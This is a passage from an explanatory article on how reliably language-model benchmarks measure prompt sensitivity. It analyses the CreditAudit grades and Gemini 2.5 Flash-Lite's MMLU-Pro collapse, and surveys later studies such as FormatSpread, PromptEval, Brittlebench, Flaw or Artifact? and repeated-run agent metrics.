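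Because the cut-offs depend on the models tested, some models always end up at the bottom. If every σ in the table fell by half, no grade would change. Adding a model can also change the other models' grades. If a fourteenth model with a σ of 0.5 were added, the cut-offs would fall to about 1.25, 1.54 and 1.98, and Qwen3-32B, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B would each drop one grade even though their scores hadn't changed.

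For products that chain many steps together, or where failures have serious consequences, Song and colleagues suggest choosing a low-fluctuation tier first and then the best score within it. Someone following this rule literally would choose Qwen3-32B (AAA) over Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (BBB). Yet Qwen3-32B's overall scores ranged from 57.00 to 61.00 and Flash-Lite's from 63.33 to 70.33. Flash-Lite's worst score beat Qwen3-32B's best, so it has first-order dominance, and nobody who judges by the overall score has a reason to take the steadier model. The choice is harder on MMLU-Pro alone, where Qwen3-32B never scored below 57 and Flash-Lite fell to 45.

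### A collapse on one benchmark

These are Flash-Lite's scores in full:

| Template | GPQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 45 | 79 | 77 | 67.00 |
| 01 | 46 | 75 | 74 | 65.00 |
| 02 | 57 | 77 | 75 | 69.67 |
| 03 | 61 | 74 | 72 | 69.00 |
| 04 | 58 | 81 | 51 | 63.33 |
| 05 | 57 | 76 | 73 | 68.67 |
| 06 | 52 | 77 | 71 | 66.67 |
| 07 | 62 | 83 | 45 | 63.33 |
| 08 | 55 | 80 | 74 | 69.67 |
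| 09 | 58 | 79 | 74 | 70.33 |

On MMLU-Pro, eight templates scored between 71 and 77, template 04 scored 51 and template 07 scored 45. The mean of 68.6 is lower than eight of the ten scores, while the median is 73.5. σ is 11.07, but would be 1.83 without the two low scores. Both lie more than three IQRs below the box in a boxplot of this column, which makes them extreme outliers. The gap between those two templates and the other eight accounts for 96% of the variance, by the formula for the variance that a collapse adds.

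The last column shows little of this. Under template 07, Flash-Lite's MMLU-Pro score fell almost 29 points from its average of 73.75 under the eight normal templates, but averaging over three benchmarks cuts the drop to 9.6. The same template also gave the model its best GPQA and TruthfulQA scores, which offset more of the loss. With a normal MMLU-Pro result, template 07 would have been the model's best, at 72.9 overall. Instead it came out at 63.33, less than four points below the model's mean. The overall σ is 2.63, but it would have been 4.27 if the three benchmarks had varied independently.

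Song and colleagues add boxplots of the overall scores to reveal the collapses that σ cannot identify, but the boxplots do not reveal them in the study's own data. Flash-Lite's overall scores have quartiles of 65.42 and 69.50, which puts the lower fence at 59.29, and no score is close to it.

The same quartile method does produce outliers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the steadiest models in the study. Its ten overall scores all lie between 78.67 and 81.33, but the middle scores are so close together that the IQR is a third of a point, and three scores fall outside the fences. Kimi K2 has two outliers, one low and one high, each about three points from its mean. Leaving aside Llama 3.3 70B, the other models have none. A reader looking for collapses in these boxplots would investigate Gemini 2.5 Pro and miss Flash-Lite.

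The plain standard deviation does better, as long as it covers one benchmark at a time. Flash-Lite's 11.07 on MMLU-Pro is more than twice the largest value for any other model. Song and colleagues report it in their main results, draw a separate map for each benchmark, and warn that an overall figure can hide a weakness on the benchmark that matters to the user. For this model, averaging over benchmarks hid far more than using σ instead of a boxplot did.

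The paper's theoretical argument for σ also fits collapses poorly. It treats prompts as points in a continuous space and assumes that, near a chosen reference prompt, the score changes linearly with distance. The variance of the score then depends on the slope and on how widely the prompts are spread, so a larger σ means a more sensitive model. This works for small, proportionate changes. But a model that scores in the seventies under eight prompts and 51 and 45 under two others of the same general kind has more likely crossed a threshold, and the slope at the reference prompt can't be used to predict a threshold farther away.

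### How much of the fluctuation is chance

Each model probably answered 100 questions per benchmark, because every benchmark score in the raw tables is a whole number. With 50 questions, all the percentages would be even, but some are odd. With 200, about half would end in .5. This inference doesn't hold if the researchers rounded each score before averaging. The MMLU-Pro benchmark has 12,032 questions (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), so the audit probably used less than 1% of them.

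Every template uses the same questions, so only the first term in the formula from Zhang and colleagues, which covers chance variation in the answers, matters for differences between templates. This term is largest when every question has the same chance of success. In that case, the standard deviation is 5 points for one benchmark of 100 questions at 50% accuracy, and between 2.2 and 2.8 points for the average of three benchmarks, depending on the model's accuracy.

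None of the thirteen overall σ values is above this limit. Flash-Lite comes closest, with 2.63 against 2.65.

The limit is generous because real models answer many questions the same way every time. Take a model that always gets 60 of the 100 questions right, always misses 20 and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 20. By chance alone, its score has a standard deviation of 2.24 points on one benchmark and 1.29 on the average of three. An estimate of σ from ten scores is also rough. If the prompts had no effect on this model, 95% of audits would still give it a σ between 0.71 and 1.88, and its grade could be AAA, AA or A.

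The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. With ten roughly normal scores per model, one σ has to be about twice the other before a standard test separates them at the 5% level. GLM-4.5-Air (σ = 2.25) and Llama 3.3 70B (σ = 2.04) have different grades, but the ratio between their σ values is only about 1.1. Even between GLM-4.5-Air and the AAA-rated Qwen3-32B (σ = 1.30), the ratio is only about 1.7.

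Seed-1.6-Flash, the steadiest model in the table, and Flash-Lite, the least steady, do pass the test. But part of the gap between them comes from scores on different benchmarks cancelling out. On TruthfulQA, both models varied by nine points, Seed-1.6-Flash from 66 to 75 and Flash-Lite from 74 to 83. Seed-1.6-Flash's overall σ would have been 1.21 if its scores on the three benchmarks had moved independently, but they happened to move in opposite directions often enough to bring it down to 0.63.

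On individual benchmarks, three of the 39 σ values exceed the chance limit. Luck could easily explain the margin for two of them, Flash-Lite on GPQA (5.78 against a limit of 4.97) and Llama 3 8B on MMLU-Pro (4.92 against 4.32). The third is Flash-Lite on MMLU-Pro, at 11.07 against 4.64. Its scores of 45 and 51 are about 6.5 and 5 standard deviations below its average under the eight normal templates, and independent chance in the answers does not explain drops that large.

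A value under the limit may still include a real prompt effect. The raw tables hold one score for each combination of model, template and benchmark, which isn't enough to separate prompt effects from chance. Running a single template ten times would show the σ that arises without changing the prompt, but it would also double the number of answers the audit needed, already about 39,000. Larger question sets would help too, since the chance limit on the full MMLU-Pro is less than half a point. When Wang and colleagues introduced that benchmark, they tried 24 prompt styles and found that scores varied by about 2%, compared with 4–5% on the older MMLU.

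If the researchers switched off random word choice, a second run would give nearly the same score, and the differences between templates would come from their wording. But the grades would not be much more reliable. A slight rewording can tip a borderline answer either way, so another ten similar templates could produce a different σ.

The means also contain sampling error from the choice of questions. Adding templates does not remove it, because all ten use the same questions. For Flash-Lite this error could be as large as 2.65 points, so its half-point lead over GLM-4.5 gives no reason to expect it to do better on the full benchmarks.

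### Ten scores and the shape of a distribution

DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have almost the same σ, 1.79 and 1.81, and means only 1.4 points apart. These are their overall scores in order:

- DeepSeek-V3-0324: 55.67, 56.00, 57.00, 58.33, 59.33, 59.33, 59.33, 59.33, 59.67, 61.33
- DeepSeek-V3.2: 54.67, 55.00, 55.33, 55.67, 57.00, 58.33, 58.33, 58.67, 59.00, 59.33

The older model may usually score about 59 and sometimes drop lower, while the newer one may switch between two levels, around 55 and around 59.

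Ten scores are too few to support either description. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The gap here is 0.5, because 40% of the older model's scores and 90% of the newer model's are at or below 59.00. Two samples of ten from the same distribution show a gap at least this large about 17% of the time, and the gap would have to reach 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. The clusters in the second list are also only about three points apart, little more than the chance limit for a single score.

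GLM-4.5-Air's low score under template 07 is a borderline case, at 2.13 standard deviations below the mean. In about 6% of samples of ten from a normal distribution, the lowest score is at least that far below the mean. Because the study includes twelve other models, one such score is unremarkable.

Small samples reveal very large drops in score, as they did for Flash-Lite on MMLU-Pro. But from two low scores out of ten, a developer cannot reliably estimate how often other prompts would cause a similar collapse. If the templates were a random sample of possible prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the share that trigger a collapse would run from about 3% to 56%.

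### What the neutrality check can detect

A template that is harder for every model would inflate every σ without revealing anything about a particular model. To rule this out, Song and colleagues averaged all the models' scores under each template. The averages were nearly the same, so the researchers concluded that fluctuation reflects individual models' sensitivity rather than the templates' difficulty.

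The check can detect a template that affects most models in the same direction, but it is very unlikely to detect one that breaks a single model. Flash-Lite's MMLU-Pro collapse under template 07 lowered its overall score by 9.6 points but the thirteen-model average by only 0.7. Even if a template made all of Flash-Lite's answers unreadable and its overall score fell to zero, the average would drop by only about five points, from around 62 to 57.

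Song and colleagues warn that their check can fail when a template adds constraints and so changes what is being tested, and they advise rewriting such templates. But they take the flat averages as a sign that their own set does not have this problem, and averages over models cannot show that.

Without Llama 3.3 70B, the models' average score ranges from 61.2 under template 07 to 63.5 under template 06. Ten of the remaining twelve models scored below their own mean under template 07, so it may be slightly harder in general, by about a point and a half. This does not explain Flash-Lite's collapse under templates 04 and 07, which affected only that model. The other eleven averaged 60.7 on MMLU-Pro under template 04 and 60.5 under template 07, compared with 60.9 over all ten templates.

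### Possible causes of the collapse

The scoring program may have failed to find the answers. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and models state their choice in many ways. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small language models, describes an MMLU-Pro scoring program that looks for five kinds of phrasing before accepting any letter followed by punctuation, and that has to ignore the "A" in "A: Let's think step by step". If Song and colleagues' program counted unreadable replies as wrong, it would have had to miss about 39% of Flash-Lite's right answers under template 07 and 31% under template 04 to produce these scores. A template that encouraged long explanations could cause this if replies hit a length limit before reaching the answer.

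Another possibility is that the two templates stopped the model from reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro when it worked through each question in writing, about 19 points more than when it answered directly. Google left the "thinking" stage off by default in Flash-Lite, unlike the other models in the family (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, *Gemini 2.5*, 2025), so an instruction to give only the option letter could stop it from reasoning at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro could still reason before a one-letter reply, and it scored 81 on MMLU-Pro under both templates.

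The other columns count against this explanation. If a style of instruction suppressed reasoning, scores should fall on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, since GPQA also requires reasoning. But Flash-Lite had its best GPQA result under template 07, and its two worst under templates 00 and 01, where it scored 77 and 74 on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3 8B, an older model with no thinking stage, scored 30 on MMLU-Pro under template 07, above its average of 24.8. Something specific to the MMLU-Pro versions of templates 04 and 07 would fit the pattern better, such as an instruction about answer format that only Flash-Lite followed in a way the program could not read.

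A technical fault could also have produced these scores, for example if requests to the model timed out during those two runs and the program marked the missing replies as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K scores varied by 18.6 points between runs with the same prompt, which shows that a single bad run can look like a collapse.

We cannot tell from the scores alone which of these happened, and the cause remains unknown. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) searches for prompt variations that make models fail, and counts a mismatch between a reply and the answer key as a model error only after an audit. It also counts failures by prompt, so that many wrong answers under one prompt are not mistaken for many separate discoveries. By that standard, Flash-Lite's 55 answers marked wrong under template 07 count as one unexplained result.

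Song and colleagues said they would release the templates and their evaluation toolkit. The wording of templates 04 and 07 would narrow the possibilities, but Flash-Lite's replies are the most direct evidence. The model failed if its replies name the wrong options, but the test is at fault if they name the right ones or break off before naming any.

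## Larger prompt experiments and the dispute over scoring errors

*CreditAudit* used ten templates, too few to show how often a change of wording makes a model's score collapse. Other researchers have tried dozens or hundreds of prompts per task. They agree that scores change with the wording, but disagree about how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the programs that mark the answers.

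### From punctuation to paraphrase

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts: the separator after a label such as "Passage", the spacing between parts, capitalization and numbering style. They kept the instruction and the worked examples the same. They called the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst formats its spread. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 points.

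In one task, the model classified passages by which of four kinds of stereotype they concerned. Accuracy was 4.3% when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer" in the prompt, and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing among four labels would give about 25%, so it doesn't explain the 4.3%. A model that gave nearly every passage the same uncommon label could score that low, so the colons may have changed which label the model chose most often rather than its ability to understand the passages.

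Testing every format on every question is expensive, so FormatSpread, a program by Sclar and colleagues, tries formats on small batches of questions and gives more batches to the promising ones. It uses half of the answers to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, its estimate was within one point of the true spread between the best and worst formats, while dividing the answers equally among the formats gave an error of up to four points. On GPT-3.5, it found a median spread of 6.4 points across tasks. The spread was at least 14.8 points for a quarter of the tasks and 56.2 for one.

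Sclar and colleagues also changed a prompt format one element at a time and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction over two successive changes. It did in about a third of cases, which is what we would expect if the accuracies were in random order. This is further evidence against the linear assumption behind *CreditAudit*'s σ.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested changes in wording rather than layout. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each everyday request and checked the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each answer with one of its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's answer was better. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18% on this measure. Its "worst performance" was 9.38% and its best was 54.86%, a gap of 45.48 points.

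Cao and colleagues got the 9.38% by taking the lowest of the eleven scores for each request and averaging those minimums, and no single style of phrasing brought the model down to it. The result depends on how many phrasings they tried. It fell from 29.18% with one to 21.01% with two, 13.95% with five and 9.38% with eleven, and was still falling by half a point with each addition. The lowest of any set of varying scores tends to fall as more are drawn. The highest and lowest of eleven draws from a bell curve lie about three standard deviations apart on average. Here the gap is 2.9 times the standard deviation of 15.61, so it adds little information beyond the standard deviation.

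Cao and colleagues also found that bad phrasings are hard to spot in advance. The three Llama 2 models they tested had the same worst phrasing for only 2% of requests. When Llama-2-70B-chat was shown the best and worst phrasing of a request and asked which would help it more, it chose correctly 59% of the time. Averaging the model's word-by-word predictions over all eleven phrasings did help, giving a single score of 31.36%, but it took several times as much computation.

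*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models from two families. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every example, and the particular combination of template and example accounted for 54% of the variability in scores on individual examples.

### Whether better models are steadier

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five models then at or near the frontier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The boxplots of their scores across prompts often overlapped, so a developer could often pick a prompt that put either of two models ahead.

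Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) take a more optimistic view in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets under 24 configurations, which included paraphrases, different worked examples, random extra characters and different levels of randomness in word choice. A question counted as stable only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in stability, and the researchers conclude that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it.

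On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the models were right 95–97% of the time and stable on 81–94% of reviews. Even on this easy task, the other 6–19% of reviews got a different answer at least once. If every answer were an independent draw with a 96% chance of success, only 38% of reviews would be stable, but that baseline is low because it treats all reviews as equally hard. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in stability. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was stable on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

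### Estimating percentiles from a fraction of the answers

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a full test of 100 prompt templates takes 1.4 million answers per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that estimates the distribution of scores across templates from about 1% of those answers.

Picture a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. A cell contains 1 if the model answers that question correctly under that template and 0 if it does not. A template's score is the average of its row. PromptEval tests a few cells and estimates the rest:

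1. It chooses the cells. Each time, it takes one of the templates with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions, so that no row or column goes short.
2. It fits a formula to the answers. Template $i$ gets a number $\theta_i$ for how much it helps, and question $j$ a number $\beta_j$ for how hard it is. The chance of a correct answer is then
$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$
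3. It estimates each template's score as a weighted average of the answers it has seen and the formula's predictions for the others.
4. It sorts the 100 estimated scores and reads off the percentiles.

The formula comes from school testing, which uses it for pupils instead of templates. In the better versions of PromptEval, $\theta_i$ depends on features of the template's text, so similar templates get similar values.

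Without such pooling, scoring each template on only a few answers creates false collapses. Suppose a tester has 200 answers for one MMLU subject, two for each of 100 templates, and the true accuracy is 60% under every template. If the tester averages each pair, about 16% of the templates will score zero, and the estimated fifth percentile will be 0% when it should be 60%.

Polo and colleagues found that 200 answers per subject, 0.81% of the grid on average, were enough to estimate the median accurately. The fifth and ninety-fifth percentiles were usually harder to estimate and needed more answers. The method's structure makes this difficulty likely, because each template has one $\theta_i$ for all questions, so the formula cannot represent a template that fails on only one type of question. About 99% of a template's estimated score comes from the formula's predictions, so a template that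 collapses for an unusual reason but is worded like others will get a score close to theirs. Even an exact fifth percentile would miss a collapse confined to four of the 100 templates.

Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models under 100 templates on the whole of MMLU. Scores averaged over the 57 subjects varied little from template to template, and Llama 3 70B Instruct always came first. But within single subjects, most models' scores under their best and worst templates differed by about ten points on average.

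Lior and colleagues address a narrower problem: how many prompts a tester needs for a reliable mean and variance. Their recipe has four steps.

1. The tester sets a tolerance. Lior and colleagues suggest an error of at most 0.01, or one percentage point, with 90% confidence.
2. The tester lists the permitted changes, such as the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options and the order of the worked examples.
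3. A reference model answers under 100 random combinations of these changes, and its mean and variance over all 100 stand in for the true values. The tester compares smaller subsets with those values and takes the smallest size at which 95% of subsets fall within the tolerance.
4. Every model then answers under that number of random prompts, and the tester publishes a boxplot of the scores.

Lior and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reference. They found that they could have used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B instead, because the number of prompts it needed was a safe upper limit for the larger model.

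The recipe can never give an answer above 100, because it draws its subsets from the same 100 prompts and the full set always matches itself. If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 11.07, as Flash-Lite's did on MMLU-Pro, a tester would need about 470 random prompts to estimate the mean to within one point with 95% confidence, but the recipe would give about 83.

It also doesn't detect rare collapses. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, a 30-point drop under 1% of prompts changes the mean by 0.003 and the variance by 0.0009, so a sample that misses the drop still meets the tolerance of 0.01 for both.

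A few hundred answers may be enough to estimate the middle of a distribution over prompts, but the fifth percentile takes several times as many. With 100 templates, the first percentile is the lowest score, and a tester who wants that is better off searching for it directly, as FormatSpread does.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), from a group mostly at Meta, is the broadest recent test. It applied four kinds of change to prompts from eight public benchmarks: word-level changes (such as typos, extra spaces and missing minor words), padding around the prompt (spaces, quotation marks or line breaks), added context (such as personas and emotional phrases), and paraphrase. A model judge checked a sample of each kind for lost meaning, and three human annotators checked the riskiest types. In 99.8% of the checked cases, the changed prompt kept everything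 needed for the answer.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the drop in percentage points under the most harmful change of that kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The headline figure of about 21% matches the drop for Llama 3.1 8B with padding. The two commercial models lose far fewer points than the open models with padding, but about as many with typos and similar noise. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing reduced its average loss from word-level changes only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

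Romanou and colleagues also report that a single prompt change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models and counts any change of order, even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings most. A stray quotation mark at the end of a prompt can affect how a reply begins, so scoring errors may partly explain some of the drops in score.

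To separate hard questions from unstable ones, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the right-or-wrong marks into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between questions in average success over all versions of the prompt. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance within a question as the prompt changes, averaged over questions. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ made up roughly half of the total variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ includes any chance variation between runs, and they call it an upper bound.

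Prompt variance can make up a high share of the total variance even when no prompt causes a collapse. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions under each of ten prompts and gets each question wrong under exactly one prompt. If the errors are spread evenly over the prompts, every prompt scores 90%. If they all occur under the same prompt, that prompt scores zero and the other nine score 100%. In both cases, each question has nine right answers and one wrong answer, so $V_{\text{item}}$ is zero and the prompt share is 100%. Detecting the collapse therefore requires the score for each prompt.

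### A published score in the smaller of two clusters

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) studies embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Recent models also take a short instruction describing the task. Public leaderboards test each model with one instruction, which the model's developer may choose.

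Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried about 40 instructions per task on six models and eleven datasets. For Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on MIRACL, a search task, the scores formed a main cluster and a smaller, higher one, and the published score was in the higher one. Someone who wrote their own instruction would be more likely to get a score in the main cluster. For the BGE models, another open family, the published scores on several tasks were instead in the lower tail, occasionally far below all the others.

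MIRACL was tested with 39 instructions, which is a small number for describing a secondary cluster. A safer claim is that the published score is unusually high. Most of the models had published scores above the median of their own distributions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this doesn't require bad faith, since a developer may simply publish the result from the instruction that worked best during development. When they gave one model its best instructions and the others their worst, each of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last. When bge-large had its best instructions and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth to third.

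### A change of wording and a change of task

The correct answer stays the same in all these experiments, so an ideal model would get the same score every time. If the facts of the task also change, an ideal model may have to do something different, and a lower score may only mean that the new version is harder.

*FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) varies the facts. An AI agent acts as a forward-deployed engineer (FDE), someone a software vendor sends to work inside a customer's organisation. The agent questions simulated staff and modifies a copy of the customer's system. In one case, a vice president at a drilling company asks for a daily summary email and a chat box. But the company is losing money because a script attributes the wrong downtime to the contractor, and the vice president has declared that part of the system off limits.

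The agent scores 0 if the customer's business results stay the same and 1 if they improve as much as under an expert's solution, minus a penalty for taking up the staff's time. The score can be negative. Yang and colleagues call each customer's setting a scenario. Each of the 20 scenarios has three to eight tasks that differ in key facts, such as which rule is out of date or who knows about it. The researchers ran each of the 95 tasks three times with each of 13 model configurations.

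Claude Opus 5.5 came first with an average of 0.56. For the three leading models (Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), the median gap between the best and worst task within a scenario was 0.34 to 0.44, and the gap exceeded 0.5 in six to eight of the 20 scenarios. A company that tried one of these models on a single version of its problem could badly misjudge how the model would do on the next version. These gaps combine real differences in difficulty with whatever chance variation remains after three runs, so they do not measure sensitivity to wording.

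Yang and colleagues also held the facts fixed and changed only the instruction, over four levels. The first explains the problem and all the rules, the second leaves out the rules, the third is also vague about the problem, and the fourth is the customer's original and possibly misguided request. On the 20 original tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 0.82, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.55, respectively. Withholding the rules lowered the three leading models' scores by 0.28 on average, and the later steps lowered them by only another 0.04 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.14). This isn't a test of rewording either, because each level gives the agent less information than the one before.

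The averages in FDE-Gym also hide the size of the worst losses. Before averaging, Yang and colleagues replace any business result below −1 with −1 so that extreme losses do not dominate. On 23 tasks, the system that Mistral Small 4 delivered scored below −1, meaning it did more harm than the expert's solution did good. A loss five times the expert's gain would count the same as a loss equal to that gain. This floor is reasonable for ranking models, but a customer worried about disasters would want the figures without it.

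### "Flaw or Artifact?"

The evidence so far assumes that the answers were scored correctly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and scored most of the answers in two ways.

The conventional way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and treat the most likely one as its answer, without reading a reply. Scored this way, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, got from 25% to 90% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge across twelve prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Twelve scores spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of only about 20, so many of the scores must lie near the two ends. For example, three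 templates at 25% and nine at 90% would give a standard deviation of 28.

Random guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%. A scorer can easily produce a similar result if it is designed to read a letter when the prompt calls for a number, or a bare letter when the prompt calls for a full sentence. Four of the twelve templates use numbers instead of letters for the options, and Hua and colleagues report that switching from letters to numbers alone reversed the ranking of four open models.

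In the second method, the model writes a reply and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether it matches the correct answer. Gemma 2 averaged 90.3% with this method, and its standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

Hua and colleagues also state that Gemma 2's accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17, or 17 points, which is impossible with the reported standard deviation of 0.005. For twelve scores with a given range, the standard deviation is smallest when one score is at each end and the other ten are exactly halfway between. For a range of 0.17, this minimum is $0.17/\sqrt{24}$, or about 0.035, seven times the reported value. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same standard deviation as the first (0.0048 against 0.0046), so the range is probably the misprint, and 0.017 would fit.

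The correction also applies to older models such as Llama-2-7B-chat, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 points under the conventional method to 1.8 under the judge, while its average rose from 37% to 56%. Some of the dramatic early results may therefore have come from the scoring. The scoring method also made a difference in FormatSpread's own data, where 24% of single changes in layout shifted accuracy by at least five points when the program matched the start of the reply to the answer, compared with 11% when it compared probabilities. Carefully written rules can work, however. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent formulas, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's.

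Rankings also became steadier, though less so on hard questions. When the judge scored the answers, the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA.

Three students checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates, and their verdicts mostly agreed with the judge's. The answers were either all right or all wrong across the templates for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA questions. The models always picked the most likely next word, so random word choice does not explain why the other questions had mixed results. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter. The figures support that claim for the benchmark average, where gains on some questions offset losses on others, but a person asking a single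 hard question could still get a right or wrong answer depending on how they phrase it.

### Unreadable answers and mistaken judges

A badly formatted answer is sometimes a real failure. If a program accepts only the letter "B" and receives a paragraph recommending the second option, the next step fails even if the advice is sound. Strict scoring is appropriate for such a product, and a lenient judge would overstate the model's reliability. But this argument doesn't justify the Gemma 2 result, because the scorer there compared probabilities that no user of the model would see.

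Some prompt sensitivity also appears where no program has to extract an answer. Cao and colleagues used a model judge throughout. Embedding models produce no written reply, so the variation that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen measured cannot come from misread replies. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on privacy questions, each phrased five ways, and used two judge models to mark the answers. Sensitivity to phrasing remained high on questions about data that concerns several people at once.

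Judges also make errors, and the tables in *Flaw or Artifact?* contain a likely case. When GPT-4o-mini judged Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers on ARC-Challenge, the average was 95.9% and the standard deviation 0.5 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers, the average was 95.1% and the standard deviation 2.0 points. A drop of seven to nine points under one of the twelve templates would roughly account for both differences. Hua and colleagues describe the two judges as highly consistent, and they are for the other six models, but here their standard deviations differ by a factor of four.

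A judge's verdicts also depend on its own prompt. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of the judging instruction and had it assess four models of similar ability. The ranking changed in 36% of the versions. The task was harder than the one Hua and colleagues set, because the judge had to pick the better of two answers without an answer key.

### Finding the cause of a low score

A tester who finds a collapse can separate most of these causes by reading the replies that the scorer marked wrong, rescoring the saved replies with a different scorer, and then running the same prompt again.

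| What the failed replies contain | Different scorer | New run, original scorer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right option in an unexpected form | Score recovers | Low again | Answer extraction |
| Clear choices of wrong options | Still low | Low again | The prompt makes the model less accurate |
| Clear choices of wrong options | Still low | Recovers | Chance |
| Nothing, or an error message | Still low | Recovers | A technical fault |
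| Reasoning that stops before an answer | Still low | Low again | A limit on the length of replies |

Reading the replies comes first because it takes little time. One person could read Flash-Lite's 55 failed replies under template 07 in an afternoon. It helps if the reader does not know which prompt produced each reply.

The new scorer has to mark the replies to every prompt, not only the suspicious one, because a lenient scorer raises scores for every prompt, partly by accepting some wrong answers. The collapse is a scoring artifact only if the gap between prompts closes. If the new scorer is a model, a second model from another company can check it, and a person can settle the cases where the two disagree. Where software will read the answers, the tester should keep both the share of replies with the right answer and the share that the software can use.

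A tester needs more new runs to check a small drop than a large one. One new run would show whether a fall as large as Flash-Lite's was a temporary fault. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, it takes about five runs of each prompt to distinguish a three-point drop from chance. With random word choice switched off, new runs can reveal only technical faults. The tester can then undo the prompt changes one at a time, as Sclar and colleagues did with colons and capitals, until the score recovers.

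## Repeated runs of AI agents

Testers can rerun a prompt to check whether a low score was a temporary fault. With AI agents, repeated runs can also show how consistently an agent completes the same task. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It calls a tool such as a web browser or a database, reads the result and decides what to do next. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, carries out these calls and may also retry failed requests or submit the finished work. An early choice can affect every later step, so an agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next.

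If the tester keeps the model, scaffold, instructions and task the same, any difference between two runs comes from chance in the model's choices or in the tools.

The coin-flipper and the specialist from the first section both average 50%, but their results differ when each task is repeated. The coin-flipper has a 0.5⁸ chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, so its pass^8 is 0.4%. The specialist's pass^8 is 50%, because it solves the same half of the tasks every time. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Over eight attempts, it is 99.6% for the coin-flipper and still 50% for the specialist. The coin-flipper is therefore more useful to someone who can check the results and keep a good one, while the specialist is more useful to someone who has to rely on every attempt.

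Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual way to estimate pass^k from test results. With $N$ tasks, $n$ runs of each and $c_i$ successes on task $i$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

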